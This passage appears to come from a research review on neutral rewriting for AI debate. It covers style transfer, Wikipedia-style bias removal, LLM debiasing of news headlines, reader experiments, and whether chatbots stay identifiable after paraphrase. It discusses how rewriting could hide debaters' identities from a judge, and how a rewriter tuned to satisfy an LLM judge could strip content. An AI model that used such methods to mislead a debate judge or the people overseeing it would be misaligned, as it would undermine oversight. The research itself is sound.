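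It is harder to say how much of the 65.8% is residual style, because a faithful paraphrase of a Bible verse still mentions prophets and the sabbath, and that content identifies the source. The baseline is also uncertain. Guessing would score about 9% if the test had equal numbers of each style. But lyrics make up 64% of the collection's validation sentences, and if the test kept those proportions, a classifier that always predicted "lyrics" would do nearly as well as the retrained one.

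Krishna and colleagues also trained a second, lighter paraphraser without filtering for different wording. Comparing the two paraphrasers avoids this difficulty because the same test was used for both.

| | Lighter paraphraser | Deeper paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 28% | 51% |
| Style recognised by the original classifier | 51.5% | 42.5% |
| Style recognised by the retrained classifier | 72.3% | 65.8% |
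| Similarity of meaning to the original (out of 100) | 83.9 | 72.5 |

The trade-off applies to removing style as well as adding it. Deeper paraphrasing left less style for a classifier to detect, but similarity of meaning fell by 11 points.

Some of the loss is easy to see in individual sentences. The paraphraser turned a statement that a machine was made of little straws of carbon into "the machine is made of straw". It also took "importuned" to mean "imported", and rewrote "Knoxville aint for me" as "I'm not in Knoxville". A current model would probably not misread "importuned". The straw error is more worrying for a debate, because the result is fluent and plausible, and a judge who sees only the restatement has no reason to suspect that "carbon" is missing.

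The paraphrasing step did improve the whole system. When Krishna and colleagues skipped it and gave the second model the original sentence, style accuracy on GYAFC fell from 67.7% to 27.5%, while similarity of meaning rose from 72.5 to 78.5. Without the paraphrase, the model mostly left the informality in place.

They also had people check 150 outputs per system. Three workers judged whether each output was grammatical and a paraphrase of its input, while a classifier still judged the style. On GYAFC, 41.3% of the system's outputs passed all three checks, compared with 10.0% and 7.3% for the two earlier models. For rewriting between modern and Shakespearean English, the figures were 47.3%, 9.3% and 7.3%. The gap is large enough to trust, though agreement between the workers was only slight to moderate.

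Changing p, a number that controls how the system picks each word, moves the system along the curve without retraining. At p = 0, it always picks the most likely word. At p = 0.9, it draws from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to 90%, so it picks less obvious words.

| Word choice on GYAFC | Correct style (classifier) | Paraphrase of the input (people) | Correct style, paraphrase and grammatical |
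|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 71.3% | 76.0% | 41.3% |
| p = 0.9 | 79.3% | 56.7% | 28.0% |

An 8-point gain in style transfer came with a 19-point loss in meaning preservation. This is a reason to use the most predictable wording available when rewriting arguments, even if some of the original style survives.

### Round-trip translation in the same role

Liu and Koehn replaced the paraphraser with translation into German or Chinese and back. They expected translation models trained on huge amounts of general text to keep the content but make the phrasing more generic. Their models were trained on 1.1 billion German–English and 241 million English–Chinese sentence pairs, far more than the 75,000 used for the earlier paraphraser. Liu and Koehn then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, to turn the translated sentences back into their originals in each of four styles: expert medical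 writing, Shakespeare, the formal half of GYAFC, and comments with the abuse removed.

The researchers compared two ways of giving the finished model a new sentence, either directly or after translating it into another language and back. Each cell in the table gives the share of outputs that a classifier assigned to the target style, followed by the BLEU score against human rewrites.

| Target style | Input left unchanged | Restyled directly | Translated first, then restyled |
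|---|---|---|---|
| Expert medical | 10.7% / 14.01 | 67.1% / 14.55 | 76.3% / 13.79 |
| Shakespeare | 0.9% / 15.35 | 73.1% / 18.69 | 84.2% / 17.35 |
| Formal (GYAFC) | 14.9% / 16.54 | 55.6% / 26.62 | 61.2% / 24.17 |
| Detoxified | 1.2% / 20.03 | 90.2% / 20.21 | 91.2% / 19.91 |

Translating first raised style accuracy and lowered BLEU in all four cases. The accuracy gain on detoxified text was less than 2 points, a difference Liu and Koehn disregard. In that task, the abuse is usually confined to a few words, and there is little other style to remove. The other gains range from about 6 to 11 points. Each figure comes from a single run, but both columns use the same trained model, so differences between training runs cannot explain the pattern.

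The fall in BLEU is harder to interpret. Liu and Koehn plausibly attribute it to some drift in meaning during translation, but BLEU also falls when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. On medical text, the unchanged input scored higher on BLEU than the translated and restyled version, although only about a tenth of the unchanged sentences were in the right style. On GYAFC and Shakespeare, the full system beat the unchanged input on both BLEU and style, so on those datasets at least, rewriting brought the text closer to what people wrote.

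These results are indirect evidence about a neutral rewriter, which would stop after the translation. The classifier graded sentences after a new style had been added, so its scores do not show how much of the old style remained in the translation.

### Prompted large models

A debate would more likely use a large model instructed to rewrite neutrally. Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Casual as an Anchor*, tested a small one, GPT-4.1-nano, on formality. They first questioned what GYAFC had been measuring. A conventional classifier accepted 91.1% of the corpus's roughly 100,000 formal sentences as formal, but GPT-4o, given a strict linguistic definition, accepted only 98 of the 1,000 it was shown. The workers of 2018 had mostly made sentences less informal, which fits their average rating of 0.38 on a scale that goes up to 3. Later work has the same problem. *Steering Large Language Models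 with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025), for instance, grades formality with a classifier fine-tuned on GYAFC, so a high score may mean little more than tidy spelling and punctuation.

Tidy text may suit a debate better than strictly formal text. The strict definition of formality calls for impersonal phrasing and hedges such as "it appears that" and "may suggest", so a rewriter that followed it would add doubt the debater never expressed and change the strength of the claim. Yu and colleagues call the level between informal and strictly formal "casual", meaning grammatical and free of slang but still direct. A rewriter that aimed for this level would have less reason to change the debater's stated confidence.

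They tested the model on 200 informal and 200 formal sentences and used GPT-4o to judge the output against the strict definition. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both misses and false positives.

| How GPT-4.1-nano learned the task | Informal to formal | Formal to informal |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Four examples from GYAFC | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Four examples from the new dataset | 0.69 | 0.80 |
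| Fine-tuning on GYAFC | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning on the new dataset | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Four examples of cautious rewriting made the model's rewrites far less formal than they were with no examples. Whoever writes the prompt for a debate rewriter can therefore greatly shift its balance between changing style and keeping meaning, perhaps unintentionally. The top scores deserve some caution, because GPT-4o also drafted the new dataset, which people then revised, and it may favour text like its own.

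Human ratings of meaning exist only for the fine-tuned models. Three annotators judged whether each rewrite that had reached the right formality still meant the same as its source. When T5-large, an older model, was trained on GYAFC, only 29% of its outputs had the right formality. Of those, 87.5% kept the meaning, largely because the model copied the source. Training on the new dataset raised the share with the right formality to 46.5% but lowered the share that kept the meaning to 69%. GPT-4.1-nano improved on both measures when the new dataset replaced GYAFC. The share with the right formality rose from 48% to 89.5%, and the share of those that kept the meaning rose from 81% to 85%. The annotators judged a different set of sentences for each model, so small differences mean little, but even the best version changed the meaning in about 15% of the rewrites that reached the right formality.

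Some of those changes would matter in an argument. GPT-4.1-nano turned "good god how old are you" into "One may wonder about the age of the individual in question", which is no longer about the person addressed. It also got some numbers wrong. T5-large dropped "No way" from a remark about two people's heights, which removed the speaker's disbelief. Yu and colleagues blame part of the problem on informal language, which often leaves out the subject or the context, so a model has to guess what is missing to make the sentence formal. A rewriter would have less to guess if debaters wrote in full sentences.

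Larger and newer models face the same trade-off in a harder task. In *HyperStyler*, Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rewrite short texts by one author in the style of another. Two of their measures run from 0 to 1. The first is how far the rewrite moves away from the original author's style, which a neutral rewriter must also do. The second is whether the original and the rewrite imply each other, as judged by a model trained for this.

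| Model | Reddit: distance / meaning | Blogs: distance / meaning | News: distance / meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.814 / 0.702 | 0.896 / 0.713 | 0.677 / 0.860 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.856 / 0.728 | 0.885 / 0.687 | 0.719 / 0.759 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.918 / 0.597 | 0.958 / 0.526 | 0.848 / 0.718 |

In all three collections, GPT-5.4 moved furthest from the original style and kept the least meaning. Some of that loss of meaning may come from imitating the new author. Shin and colleagues built a plain paraphraser on T5-large that had no author to imitate. On Reddit, it reached a distance of 0.896 and kept more of the meaning, at 0.718. A rewriter that only has to remove style may therefore lose less meaning for the same change in style than these models did.

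GPT-5.4 also did better in human evaluation than on the automatic measure. Raters gave it 1.17 for content and the best system 1.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did not assess GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-5-mini, so the automatic score is the only evidence that GPT-5.4 loses more meaning than those two models.

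## Removing biased wording from encyclopedia and news text

A debate rewriter would try to remove a text's slant without adding a new one, whereas formality rewriting replaces one style with another. The closest existing task is removing biased wording from reference works and news. Wikipedia's volunteers have done this by hand for two decades. Under their neutral point of view policy, they are supposed to avoid stating opinions as facts and to prefer nonjudgmental language, among other things. An editor who changes a sentence to follow the policy can cite it in the note attached to the edit.

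Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, used those notes to build a training set. They collected 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 whose editors had cited the policy, and kept only those that changed a single sentence. They dropped spelling and grammar corrections, edits that added references, and edits that changed more than half of the words. The resulting Wiki Neutrality Corpus pairs 181,496 biased sentences with their neutral versions. On average, a biased sentence has 28 words, and the editor changed about four of them.

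Pryzant and colleagues sorted a random sample of 500 pairs by hand into three types of bias, except for the 5.6% that were noise.

| Type of bias | Share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: loaded words that imply a point of view | 57.7% | "gameplay is pilfered from DDR" | "gameplay is based on DDR" |
| Epistemological: wording that makes a claim seem more or less believable | 25.0% | "books revealing a vast world conspiracy" | "books alleging a vast world conspiracy" |
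| Demographic: assumptions about gender, race or another group | 11.7% | "A lead programmer usually spends his career" | "Lead programmers often spend their careers" |

These edits differ in how much they change the content. The demographic edit leaves the point about programmers almost intact. Replacing "pilfered from" with "based on" in the sentence about DDR, a dance video game, removes an accusation of theft, which may have been the writer's point or only a figure of speech. The epistemological edit changes what the writer claims, because revealing a conspiracy implies that it exists, while alleging one does not.

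Changing "revealing" to "alleging" would understate the case if the conspiracy were real. Pryzant and colleagues saw this problem and suggested adding fact-checking so that a system could leave true presuppositions alone. A debate rewriter can't do this, because the judge is there to decide which claims are true. It could keep "revealing" for both sides, which lets a debater present a disputed claim as fact, or change it to "alleging" for both sides, which also casts doubt on claims the opponent has already conceded.

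### Two systems trained on the edits

Pryzant and colleagues built two systems and trained them on the simplest quarter or so of the corpus, in which the editor had changed or deleted one word. The first system, called modular, has a detector and an editor. For each word i in the sentence, the detector estimates the probability p_i that the word is biased. It uses BERT, an early language model, together with lists of words that linguists associate with bias, such as hedges and verbs that presuppose a fact. The editor is a translation model that represents each word as a list of numbers h_i. The detector's estimate enters through

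h′_i = h_i + p_i · v,

where v is a single learned vector, the same for every word. The more suspicious the word, the more of v goes into its representation, and the editor learns to treat a large dose of v as a reason to change the word. Users can also set p_i by hand to choose which words the system changes. The second system, called concurrent, has no separate detector. BERT reads the sentence and a decoder writes out the neutral version directly.

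A model trained on this task can fall back on copying, because nearly every word of the correct output is already in the input. Pryzant and colleagues therefore gave words that appear only in the neutral version 1.3 times the normal weight in the training loss. They also pretrained the decoders to restore scrambled sentences, as Subramanian and colleagues did. For this they used 385,639 neighbouring sentences that editors had left unchanged, so that the decoders learned how neutral text reads.

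They tested the systems on 1,000 sentences and hired crowdworkers to compare originals with edited versions, without telling them which was which. The workers rated the difference in bias from −2 to 2, where a negative score means the edited version is less biased. They rated the change in meaning from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

| Version | Same as the editor's | BLEU | Bias | Change in meaning |
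|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 0% | 91.3 | – | – |
| Suspect word deleted | 38.2% | 92.4 | −0.32 | 1.11 |
| Modular system | 45.8% | 93.5 | −0.47 | 1.00 |
| Concurrent system | 44.9% | 93.9 | −0.42 | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia editor | 100% | 100 | −0.55 | 1.13 |

Both systems came fairly close to the editors in reducing bias. The editors' versions scored only −0.55 on a scale that goes down to −2, so even expert neutralising made a modest difference to workers who were looking for one. The editors also changed the meaning more than either system did. Readers therefore seem to count some of a sentence's bias as part of its meaning, although the workers agreed less about meaning than about bias.

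As with formality, copying the input unchanged gets a high BLEU score, here 91.3. Exact agreement with the editor, however, is too strict a measure. Pryzant and colleagues read 50 of the systems' errors and found that 42% were edits that differed from the editor's, but four-fifths of those still neutralised the sentence. In another 38%, the system changed nothing.

The systems also worked on text outside Wikipedia, but showed the same trade-off between changing style and keeping meaning as formality rewriting did. On sentences from Donald Trump's campaign speeches, the modular system scored −0.56 for bias and 1.05 for change in meaning. The concurrent system changed the meaning less, scoring 0.76, but its bias score of −0.13 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The modular system turned "amazing Americans" into "Americans", which loses little meaning. In a passage from a collection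 of partisan books and magazines, the concurrent system turned "Activists have filed a lawsuit" into "Critics have filed a lawsuit", which changes the description of the plaintiffs but is not obviously more neutral.

Some loaded words are also the most informative ones available. When Pryzant and colleagues had the modular system replace "massacre" in a sentence about a man responsible for one, the output was "incident", which doesn't tell the reader that many people died. In a debate about that man's record, this edit would remove the charge against him.

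### Prompted models on the same task

A prompted language model needs no training pairs. In *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4 Wikipedia's neutrality policy and 200 biased sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus to edit. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. Excluding common function words, it added or removed about 14 words per sentence, compared with the editors' four. With a plain prompt, adding an instruction to edit only what was necessary raised the share of GPT-4's removals that matched the editors' from 37% to 47%, but lowered the share of the editors' removals that it caught from 77% to 67%.

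Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed 147 crowdworkers an original sentence with both rewrites, and they chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time. They also tended to find it more fluent, so its tidier grammar may have swayed them. In some cases, GPT-4 arguably applied the policy better than the editor had. When an article said a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, the editor changed this to "treats", while one version of the GPT-4 prompt produced "claims to treat".

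Models were much worse at recognising bias than at removing it. The best combination of model and prompt distinguished biased sentences from their neutral versions with 64% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Across prompts, GPT-3.5 called too many sentences biased and Mistral-Medium called too few. The models did best on sentences with strongly subjective words, but such words also misled them. They marked one sentence as biased because it contained "hypocrite", although it only reported what an advertisement had called Barack Obama. In a debate, a rewriter could make the same mistake with an accurate quotation and soften it until it no longer matches the source.

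Professional editors were less impressed than the crowdworkers. In *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing* (Baris Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues, 2024), two news editors graded rewrites of 50 biased sentences from American news. They judged 62% of GPT-4's rewrites fully unbiased, but only 24% kept all the facts and 26% kept the whole meaning. They judged 84% of ChatGPT's rewrites fully unbiased, but found that 42% of them made unnecessary changes and altered the writer's style. An older model fine-tuned on the Wikipedia edits kept all the facts in 78% of its rewrites, but only 34% were fully unbiased.

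In one of the sentences, states had "blind-sided" the Trump administration by agreeing to accept refugees. GPT-4 wrote that the states had chosen to accept them. The editors had marked "blind-sided" as loaded, but the word also conveys that the decision surprised the administration, and the rewrite omits this. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. But any model would face the same difficulty with "blind-sided", because the word conveys both the slant and the fact.

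### What a lower detector score measures

Hiring editors to grade every rewrite is expensive, so developers often use an automatic bias detector instead. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that writes news articles from Reddit discussions, flags biased sentences and offers neutral replacements. Its detector is a classifier trained on news sentences that experts labelled biased or unbiased. Two of the rewriters are small models trained on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. A third version adds a GPT model, which tries again when the first attempt is not neutral enough.

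| Rewriter | Fall in the detector's bias probability | ROUGE-L with neutral references |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 82.1% | 0.958 |
| BART | 84.7% | 0.965 |
| BART, then a GPT model | 91.5% | 0.963 |

ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, with 1 for identical texts. A score of 0.96 suggests that content was preserved very well, but a system that changed nothing would also score highly, because the score compares its output with a neutral reference text, which in this corpus is usually the original with a few words changed. BART's BLEU score of 93.0 is only slightly above the 91.3 that Pryzant and colleagues got from unchanged sentences, although the two test sets differ.

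The sample rewrites show that small edits can be enough to pass the detector. The detector gave a bias score of 0.87 to a sentence that described tariffs as a continuation of "these contentious dynamics" between the United States and China. The rewriter deleted "contentious". In two other sentences, it replaced "serves as a poignant example of" with "illustrates" and shortened "a careful blend of diplomacy" to "a blend of diplomacy". These edits are reasonable, but they seem very unlikely to change any reader's view of the trade dispute. Ghosh and colleagues did not test the rewrites on readers.

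The measured reduction in bias also depends on the tool used to measure it. In *UnBias-Plus*, Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) tested two rewriters on 175 biased sentences from the same collection that Ghosh and colleagues used to train their detector. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rewriters removed 57.5% and 60.6% of the bias and invented content in 5.3% and 3.6% of cases. The systems and test sentences differ too, so the lower figures do not show that these rewriters are worse.

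*Par-ITA* (Maggini, Fomsgaard and colleagues, 2026), a study of Italian news, gives the clearest comparison of a detector with human judgment. A disinformation researcher and a journalist picked out 825 hyperpartisan paragraphs, which take an extreme or one-sided view through devices such as sarcasm, slanted framing or selective facts. Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, then wrote one neutral version and two other partisan versions of each. Annotators corrected these, which gave 2,475 pairs. The neutral versions needed the most work. Qwen fully succeeded on 44.4% of them, and the annotators edited 67.8%. Qwen typically failed by leaving in loaded terms or the slanted framing, or by missing the irony.

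Maggini and colleagues then used the corpus to test other models. A classifier judged whether each rewrite was neutral, and two experts rated 50 rewrites per model on a single scale from 1 to 5 that combined neutrality and preservation of meaning. These are the results for the large models, which were given only a prompt.

| Model | Rewrites classified as neutral | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 100% | 3.96 |
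| Qwen3-30B | 98% | 3.42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94% | 3.10 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 98% | 2.52 |
| Apertus-70B | 99% | 1.64 |

The classifier scored the best and worst models almost the same. A low human rating doesn't prove that the classifier was wrong about neutrality, because the rating also covers meaning. Some low-rated rewrites were neutral, but only because the model had cut the substance or replaced it with generalities. Apertus-70B sometimes repeated the same neutral paragraph. Similarity to the human-written neutral version predicted the ratings much better than the classifier did.

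GPT-4o-mini, the language model used as a judge, made a different error. It tended to label paragraphs about COVID, immigration or climate change hyperpartisan whatever their wording. Its agreement with the two experts on whether Qwen's rewrites had succeeded was 0.30 and 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.69. A debate rewriter tuned to satisfy such a judge might remove the topic along with the slant.

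Even an accurate detector would measure only a property of the text, while a debate judge's reaction also depends on what the judge notices and already believes. People often overlook biased wording. Pryzant and colleagues asked crowdworkers to find the one word in a sentence that a Wikipedia editor had changed for bias. The crowdworkers found it 54% of the time, and the modular system's detector found it 76% of the time. So a rewriter can remove words that a detector weighs heavily but most readers would have missed. Readers may also object to the claim itself, which a faithful rewrite has to keep.

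### Two experiments with readers

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested whether neutralised headlines change readers' reactions. For both experiments, they registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. On 26 April 2025 they took 20 recent opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. They asked 121 conservatives to rate how trustworthy each headline was and kept the ten with the lowest ratings, so that rewriting would have plenty of room to help.

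For the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotionally charged words with milder synonyms and left the viewpoint and sentence structure alone. The second experiment used the same ten headlines, but allowed the model to rephrase whole sentences. Both prompts told it to keep all criticism, not to add or delete facts, and to make at most two edits per sentence unless more were strictly necessary. One headline about an executive order shows the difference:

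| Version | Headline | What the subheading says the order does |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate | Makes it easier for businesses to discriminate in hiring |
| Words replaced | Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate | The same |
| Reframed | Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination | Is intended to simplify hiring regulations, which could permit discriminatory practices |

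The first experiment had 176 conservative participants after exclusions. Each read all ten headlines, each shown at random in its original or milder version. They rated each headline from 1 to 7 on whether it was trustworthy, whether it told the whole story, and whether they would be open to considering its perspective. At the end, they saw the headlines again and rated each one's bias against conservatives from 0 to 6. The second experiment repeated this procedure three months later with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, and each group rated bias against its own side.

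The table shows how much the rewriting changed the average rating, in points on those scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Rating | Words replaced, conservatives | Reframed, conservatives | Reframed, liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against the reader's side | −0.09 (−0.22 to 0.04) | −0.34 (−0.48 to −0.20) | 0.03 (−0.11 to 0.17) |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.48) | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.27) |
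| Tells the whole story | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.26) | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.12)* |
| Open to its perspective | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.16) | 0.32 (0.22 to 0.42)* | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.20)* |

The figures with an asterisk come from an additional analysis that combined the participants with simulated readers. For conservatives, that analysis gave slightly larger effects than the main one.

Replacing words had no detectable effect on any of the four ratings, and the intervals are narrow enough to rule out an increase in trust of more than about a sixth of a point on a seven-point scale. Reframing changed all four ratings among conservatives without causing a backlash among liberals, who trusted the reframed headlines slightly more. But in the second experiment, a one standard deviation increase in a reader's familiarity with the topic was associated with 0.89 more points of trust, more than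 twice the effect of reframing on conservatives.

When a separate group of 100 conservatives saw both versions from the first experiment side by side, they rated the milder wording as less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1. The participants in the experiment saw only one version of each headline, so they had no "attack" to compare with "criticism". The side-by-side ratings that Pryzant and colleagues and Ashkinaze and colleagues collected may therefore overstate what a reader of a single version would notice. A debate judge who sees only the restatement also has no other version to compare it with.

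Feroz and Kunst also ran both experiments on simulated readers. They gave a language model the age, gender, race and attitude scores of a real participant and told it to answer as that person would. In the first experiment, the simulated readers reacted to the milder words, although the human readers had not. When o3-mini simulated the readers, perceived bias fell by 0.44 points and trust rose by 0.27. The effects on all four ratings were also statistically significant with five other OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.

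The simulations did better in the second experiment, where reframing had an effect, but they exaggerated it. Reframing reduced perceived bias by 0.16 points across all participants, while the six models predicted reductions of 0.30 to 0.58. Three of the models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. The models also predicted that people who identify strongly with their political side would respond most, but strength of identification made no difference among the human participants. Reframing had its largest effects on people with little trust in the media. Newer models were no more accurate, and GPT-5 made the largest overestimates for three of the four effects.

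A developer who tested a debate rewriter on simulated human judges could therefore conclude that it works when it has no effect on real people. If the debate's judge is itself a language model, though, its sensitivity to single words matters, and substituting milder synonyms might help more than it does with people. The simulated readers are only weak evidence for that, because they were playing a role and rating headlines, not deciding who had won an argument.

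The human results are also limited because the ten headlines came from one outlet and one month, and Feroz and Kunst selected them for being distrusted, not by accuracy. A headline gives readers nothing to check it against, whereas a debate judge reads the reasons and the other side's reply. Participants also rated their trust, not whether the claims were true. Feroz and Kunst warn that the same reframing could make readers more receptive to false content. In a debate, a rewriter that made both sides seem more trustworthy would not help the judge decide which was right.

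### Whether reframing is still neutral rewriting

Feroz and Kunst conclude that perceived bias depends mainly on how a text frames an issue and much less on individual words. If so, a debate rewriter would have to risk changing the content to reduce perceived bias, because readers did not react to the edits least likely to change it. But in the second prompt, the researchers did more than call for deeper edits. They also asked for wording that "aligns with a conservative communication style", so the model was adapting liberal headlines to the readers who disliked them. That is closer to tailoring a message to its audience than to neutral rewriting, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Adapting arguments to the judge's politics would add persuasion, which a debate rewriter is meant to remove.

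Reframing the headlines also changed some of their content. Raters compared each original with its rewritten version and saw a factual claim added, removed or altered in 38.1% of their judgments for reframing, compared with 24.0% for word replacement. In the example, the model added the purpose of simplifying regulations, which isn't in the original subheading, although the prompt forbade new facts. This addition makes the order look more favourable.

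Feroz and Kunst argue that such changes did not drive the results, because the effects stayed the same when they controlled for how similar in meaning raters had found each pair of headlines. This check is weak because both versions of a headline share one similarity rating, and readers were randomly assigned to a version. Controlling for the rating would therefore leave the estimated effect almost unchanged even if altered content had caused all of it. A better test would be to check whether reframing worked equally well on the headlines whose meaning had changed least, though ten headlines are too few to give much confidence in the result.

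Some reframing changes only presentation. A rewriter can state the policy before the criticism, or give both sides' points the same prominence, without changing any claim. Adding attribution or hedging can change the claim itself. Suppose a rewriter changes "The order is a license to discriminate" to "The order is viewed as permitting discrimination." An opponent who proves that the order permits no discrimination has refuted the first sentence but not the second, which is true as long as somebody views the order that way. The rewrite has therefore protected the debater from the strongest reply.

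Wikipedia's editors make this kind of change on purpose. In another pair from the corpus, a new downtown that "will bring back" something becomes one that "its promoters hope will bring back" it. An encyclopedia has reason to report who holds an opinion without endorsing it. In a debate, the judge already knows that each claim comes from one of the debaters, so a rewriter gains nothing by attributing it to unnamed others. Some researchers measure content preservation by checking for entailment between the original and the rewrite. This check should catch many of these changes if it runs in both directions, because an order can be viewed as discriminatory without being discriminatory.

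## Identifying who wrote a text after it has been rewritten

Most of the classifiers described so far looked for the attribute that the rewriter was trying to change. Authorship is a stricter test because the experimenter knows who wrote each text, nobody asks the rewriter to preserve the author's identity, and any of the author's habits can reveal it, whether or not they count as style.

### Telling chatbots apart after a paraphrase

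In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier can tell which chatbot wrote an answer. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 answers from each. They fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 answers per chatbot to identify the author, then tested it on the remaining 1,000 from each. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

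They then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers in three ways: paraphrasing them, translating them into Chinese, and summarising each in one paragraph. They trained a new classifier on each kind of rewrite, so this is a fresh-classifier test on finished text. They also tested four smaller open models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chatbots (chance 20%) | Four open models (chance 25%) |
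|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Answer written under a 100-word limit | – | 93.0% |
| Answer written without formatting | – | 91.4% |

(For the chatbots' original answers, the rewriting experiment lists 97.8%, while the rest of the paper gives 97.1%.)

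Paraphrasing removed less than a tenth of the classifier's advantage over guessing, and summarising removed about half. GPT-4o mini was told only to keep the meaning when paraphrasing, so a rewriter told to write neutrally might remove more.

### Whether the surviving signal is meaning

Sun and colleagues infer that the meaning of an answer does more to identify its author than its exact words do. The translations support part of this. A Chinese text shares almost no words with its English source, so the exact words cannot be necessary for identifying the author. But a paraphrase or a translation preserves much besides meaning.

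In one of their examples, GPT-4o answered a question about coping with loneliness with a numbered list of eleven suggestions, each with a bold heading, and ended with a reminder that everyone experiences loneliness differently. The paraphrase keeps the suggestions, their order, the numbering and the bold, with nearly the same reminder and about the same length. Formatting marks alone were enough for 73% accuracy, so a classifier could identify many such paraphrases without using their meaning.

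The base versions of the four open models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, write mostly plain text, and a classifier that saw only their formatting was right 38.5% of the time. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy on their full texts from 87.3% to 71.7%, or about 16 points, compared with 4 points for the instruction-trained versions. We would expect this larger drop if formatting that survives paraphrasing helps to identify the author, but the comparison is only a rough check because the two groups differ in other ways too.

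The cues also overlap. The classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy after the punctuation and formatting were removed and the words were shuffled, so vocabulary alone is nearly enough. When several cues can each identify the author, removing one lowers accuracy only slightly. High accuracy after a paraphrase therefore doesn't show which of the remaining cues the classifier is using.

Some of the differences that survive rewriting are in content. On the loneliness question, Claude advised getting enough sleep, eating healthy meals and keeping a journal, none of which GPT-4o mentioned. GPT-4o recommended limiting social media, while Claude suggested joining social media groups. A faithful rewriter has to keep these differences, and a classifier trained on thousands of answers can learn which chatbot tends to give which advice.

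Even the summary of GPT-4o's answer mentions all eleven suggestions in their original order, but it drops the list, the bold type and the explanation under each heading. Brevity probably isn't the main reason that summaries are harder to identify. When the four open models wrote their own answers in a single paragraph of at most 100 words, the classifier was right 93.0% of the time. When GPT-4o mini summarised their longer answers in a paragraph, accuracy was 57.5%. Each model chose the words and content of its own short answers, whereas GPT-4o mini chose them for all the summaries.

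So a rewriter that composes a fresh paragraph seems to hide the author much better than one that works through the text point by point, but it loses detail. The summary keeps the point that volunteering can foster a sense of community and omits the advice on where to look for opportunities. In a debate, the omitted detail could be the evidence for a claim.

*Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (Tao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that models can be identified by what they mention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o described the same 10,000 images, and a classifier identified which model wrote a description 99.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 95% after another model paraphrased the descriptions. It was 92.9% when each description was reduced to a list of keywords, which has no sentences and hardly any tone.

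Claude tended to write about lighting, Gemini about camera angle, and GPT-4o about the main objects and their layout. The keywords still come from each model's vocabulary, so this test doesn't fully separate what a model mentions from how it phrases it. But a rewriter probably couldn't hide a preference for camera angles without deleting the remarks about them.

Both sides of a debate are often the same model, as in the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues, so there may be little signature to hide at first. Sun and colleagues compared answers that one Llama model had produced with different methods of picking words, and could not tell any two methods apart with more than 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. But training can create a signature. When they fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, a classifier told the copies apart 98.9%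 of the time.

Training can also make models harder to tell apart. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in distinguishing the two models fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. Training two debaters to write alike may therefore hide their identities better than paraphrasing their text afterwards, though training them to win debates could make their writing diverge again.

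### The same papers in a neutral style

Keeping a text's subject fixed while replacing the writing can show how much of an author's signature is topic. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, using the abstracts of 1,232 AI papers by 203 authors. They included no papers published after 2022, so that no modern chatbot had helped write them. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, turned the source text of each paper into a bullet-point outline. The same model then wrote a new abstract from the outline, without seeing the original abstract or knowing the author.

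Their classifier, trained on real abstracts, predicts who wrote a new abstract from the three most similar abstracts by known authors. It identified the right author for 53.2% of the real abstracts in the test set and 31.0% of the neutral ones. Random guessing among the 203 authors would be right about 0.5% of the time.

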